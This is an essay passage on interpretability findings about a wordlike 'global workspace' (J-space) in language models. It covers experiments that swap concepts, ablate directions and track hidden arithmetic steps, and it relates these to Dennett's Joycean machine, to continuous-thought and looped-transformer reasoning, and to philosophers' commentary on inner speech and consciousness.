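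To test wide availability, the researchers made the same swap in prompts that asked for different facts. In one example from Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), they replaced France with China, and the model answered questions about the capital, language, continent and currency with Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. A larger test used 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The right answer for the new concept came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Countries worked best and number words worst.

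These contents don't control everything the model does. The researchers showed it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. In Dennett's terms, specialists handle most of the processing whether or not a content becomes famous.

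### How narrow the unspoken channel is

The researchers estimate that about 25 J-space directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and that they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the hidden states. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at any comma, and only one or two in a single layer. When the list was 80 words from one category, such as animals, the lens showed nearly all of them within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. The researchers think the J-space was holding the category instead of 80 separate items.

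So a channel that can hold a lot of information may carry few contents that the rest of the network can use flexibly. Looped transformers and Coconut both pass on whole hidden states, but their streams could still be narrow in Dennett's sense. This is a conjecture, since Gurnee and colleagues studied ordinary models.

In the last few layers, information about the token the model is about to write replaces the unspoken contents. Coconut feeds back the top-layer state, so unless training changes what that layer holds, it may return mostly a prediction of the next word and lose the contents of the middle layers. LT-Tuning can avoid this by taking its hidden state from a lower layer.

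One experiment resembles the use of filler. The researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, so the words it wrote were fixed in advance, like dots. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in higher ones, so both steps appeared at a single position. Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in the same way, with 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the readout at successively higher layers.

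An ordinary transformer can therefore run a short serial stream without words, but the stream ends at the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing tokens and reading them back may be one way the model uses its workspace.

They also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position. In the most severe version, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero, while the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. On GSM8K, the model lost much less accuracy when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. This is good evidence that written steps can partly replace the unspoken contents.

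### What the lens can't show

The lens is designed to find words, so it can't establish that a model reasons mainly in words. Gurnee and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by building a representation of each hidden step without the lens and splitting it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they also prevented the remainder swap from affecting the J-space, the 28% fell to 6%.

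For concepts with a one-word name, then, the wordlike part seems to account for most of the effect. The test provides much less evidence about contents with no short name. The lens shows a phrase such as "prompt injection" only as two separate words, and it may show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. Its readouts make little sense in roughly the first third of the layers.

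Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory, connect the J-space results to Dennett in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They write that many later computations can use the same J-space content, which gives it what Dennett calls "clout" or "fame in the brain". They also stress that the brain's workspace depends on loops that sustain activity, whereas a transformer's pass runs only from earlier layers to later ones and only in response to input. A looped transformer has part of what they find missing, since it returns its states to earlier layers, but it still needs an input to start it.

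In the same collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long distinguish a privileged set of representations, which the model can report and reason with, from a unified stream, whose contents also share mechanisms and influence what comes next. They find strong evidence of a set. They also see signs of a stream, including the intermediate values in arithmetic, but aren't convinced. The distinction matters for the comparison with Dennett because his Joycean machine is a stream.

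None of these researchers claims to have shown that the model has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position, and Butlin's group remains highly uncertain. They also note that, for Dennett, a content's being conscious consists only in its being available for reasoning and report, so he would reject a further question about experience.

### Drafts and superposed paths

In Dennett's model of the mind, a serial machine runs on top of many fragmentary drafts and promotes some of them in turn. A continuous thought that holds several paths through a graph is more like the drafts than the serial stream, because no path has been selected yet.

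However, Dennett's drafts compete, and most of them fade. The trained network in *Reasoning by Superposition* is closer to this than the one in the proof, because it came to favour one path. Both networks hold all the candidates in one vector, whereas Dennett's drafts are spread across the brain and never come together in one place.

An ordinary model usually settles on one candidate within a single pass. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and put a blend of two country names in the next position:

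(1 − α) × e(B) + α × e(A)

They varied α from 0 to 1. In the lower layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from country B to country A as α rose. In the layers from a little over a third of the way up, where J-space contents begin to make sense, it stayed close to country B until some value of α, then switched sharply to country A. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for evidence of this kind, because a sudden, all-or-none response is a signature of conscious access in brains.

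One candidate also won out in Wu and colleagues' mixtures of likely next words. When a model has learned to keep several candidates, its thoughts still come in order, but each thought contains several drafts, and the model may not have to choose among them until it answers. This process is serial, but it involves less of the selection that produces a single stream in Dennett's account.

### Philosophers on language models and inner speech

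Few philosophers seem to have applied the Joycean machine to language models by name. The closest proposal is Cameron Buckner's draft essay *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, which treats the language model as one component of a larger system. The model could play some of the roles that inner speech plays in children's development and adults' problem-solving, and so might help the other components become more flexible and more able to act on their own.

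In Buckner's arrangement, the language model corresponds to the words in Dennett's account, and the rest of the system corresponds to the specialists. In the comparison with chain of thought, the specialists are inside the language model, and its written text is the stream. A model with continuous thoughts can therefore still have a stream without words, but removing the words from Buckner's system would probably remove most of what its language model contributes.

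*Generality* compares chain of thought with slow, deliberate reasoning. It also suggests that the single thread of a model's context window, the sequence of tokens the model works from, may produce something like the sense of a unified self. Continuous thoughts would keep this thread, since each one is added to the sequence. Loops add computation at each position without adding anything to the sequence.

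*Reflecting on Language and Cognition in Large Language Models* uses a different part of Dennett's philosophy, the idea that people attribute understanding to a system based on its behaviour because doing so helps them predict what it will do. On this view, the format of a model's hidden steps matters only to the extent that it changes the behaviour people see.

### Whether the analogy needs words

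In Dennett's story, self-talk was useful because words linked parts of the brain that had no good connection. A transformer's layers already share a format, so a vector fed back into the first layer doesn't do the job that words did for early humans. This is the best argument against applying his analogy to wordless reasoning.

People can also learn words from each other, as when a child picks up "carry the one" from a teacher and uses it silently for life. A vector from one network is useless to another unless somebody trains a translation between them, so continuous thoughts couldn't spread through a culture as Dennett's memes do. A machine without words would also have no way to urge itself on or remind itself to stay on track.

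The best reply is that Dennett calls the stream only largely verbal, and counts wordless images among the things that shape a mind. What he calls fame in the brain depends on what a content does, whatever its format. Ismael makes a similar point about her ship, which doesn't need a screen to display its chart. The chart could stay in the ship's computer, in a form that only the systems using it can read, and still guide the ship.

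Human thinking may also be less verbal than Dennett's examples suggest. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* cites research that lists "unsymbolized thinking" as a form of inner experience. In one example, a woman wonders whether a friend will pick her up in his car or his pickup truck. If she can wonder this without words or pictures, then some human thinking is already wordless. But the example can't show that people could sustain a long chain of such thoughts, or have them without first learning a language.

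The reply seems right about how the machine runs, because serial order and wide availability don't depend on words. Looped models and continuous thoughts can in principle have both. The objection is stronger on how people acquire the machine and use it to prompt themselves.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the contents they found are tied to words because a language model can act only by producing tokens. If so, a model that also generates images might develop a visual part of its workspace. Researchers could test this by looking for image-like contents that serve many different tasks and swapping them, as the Anthropic team swapped France for China.
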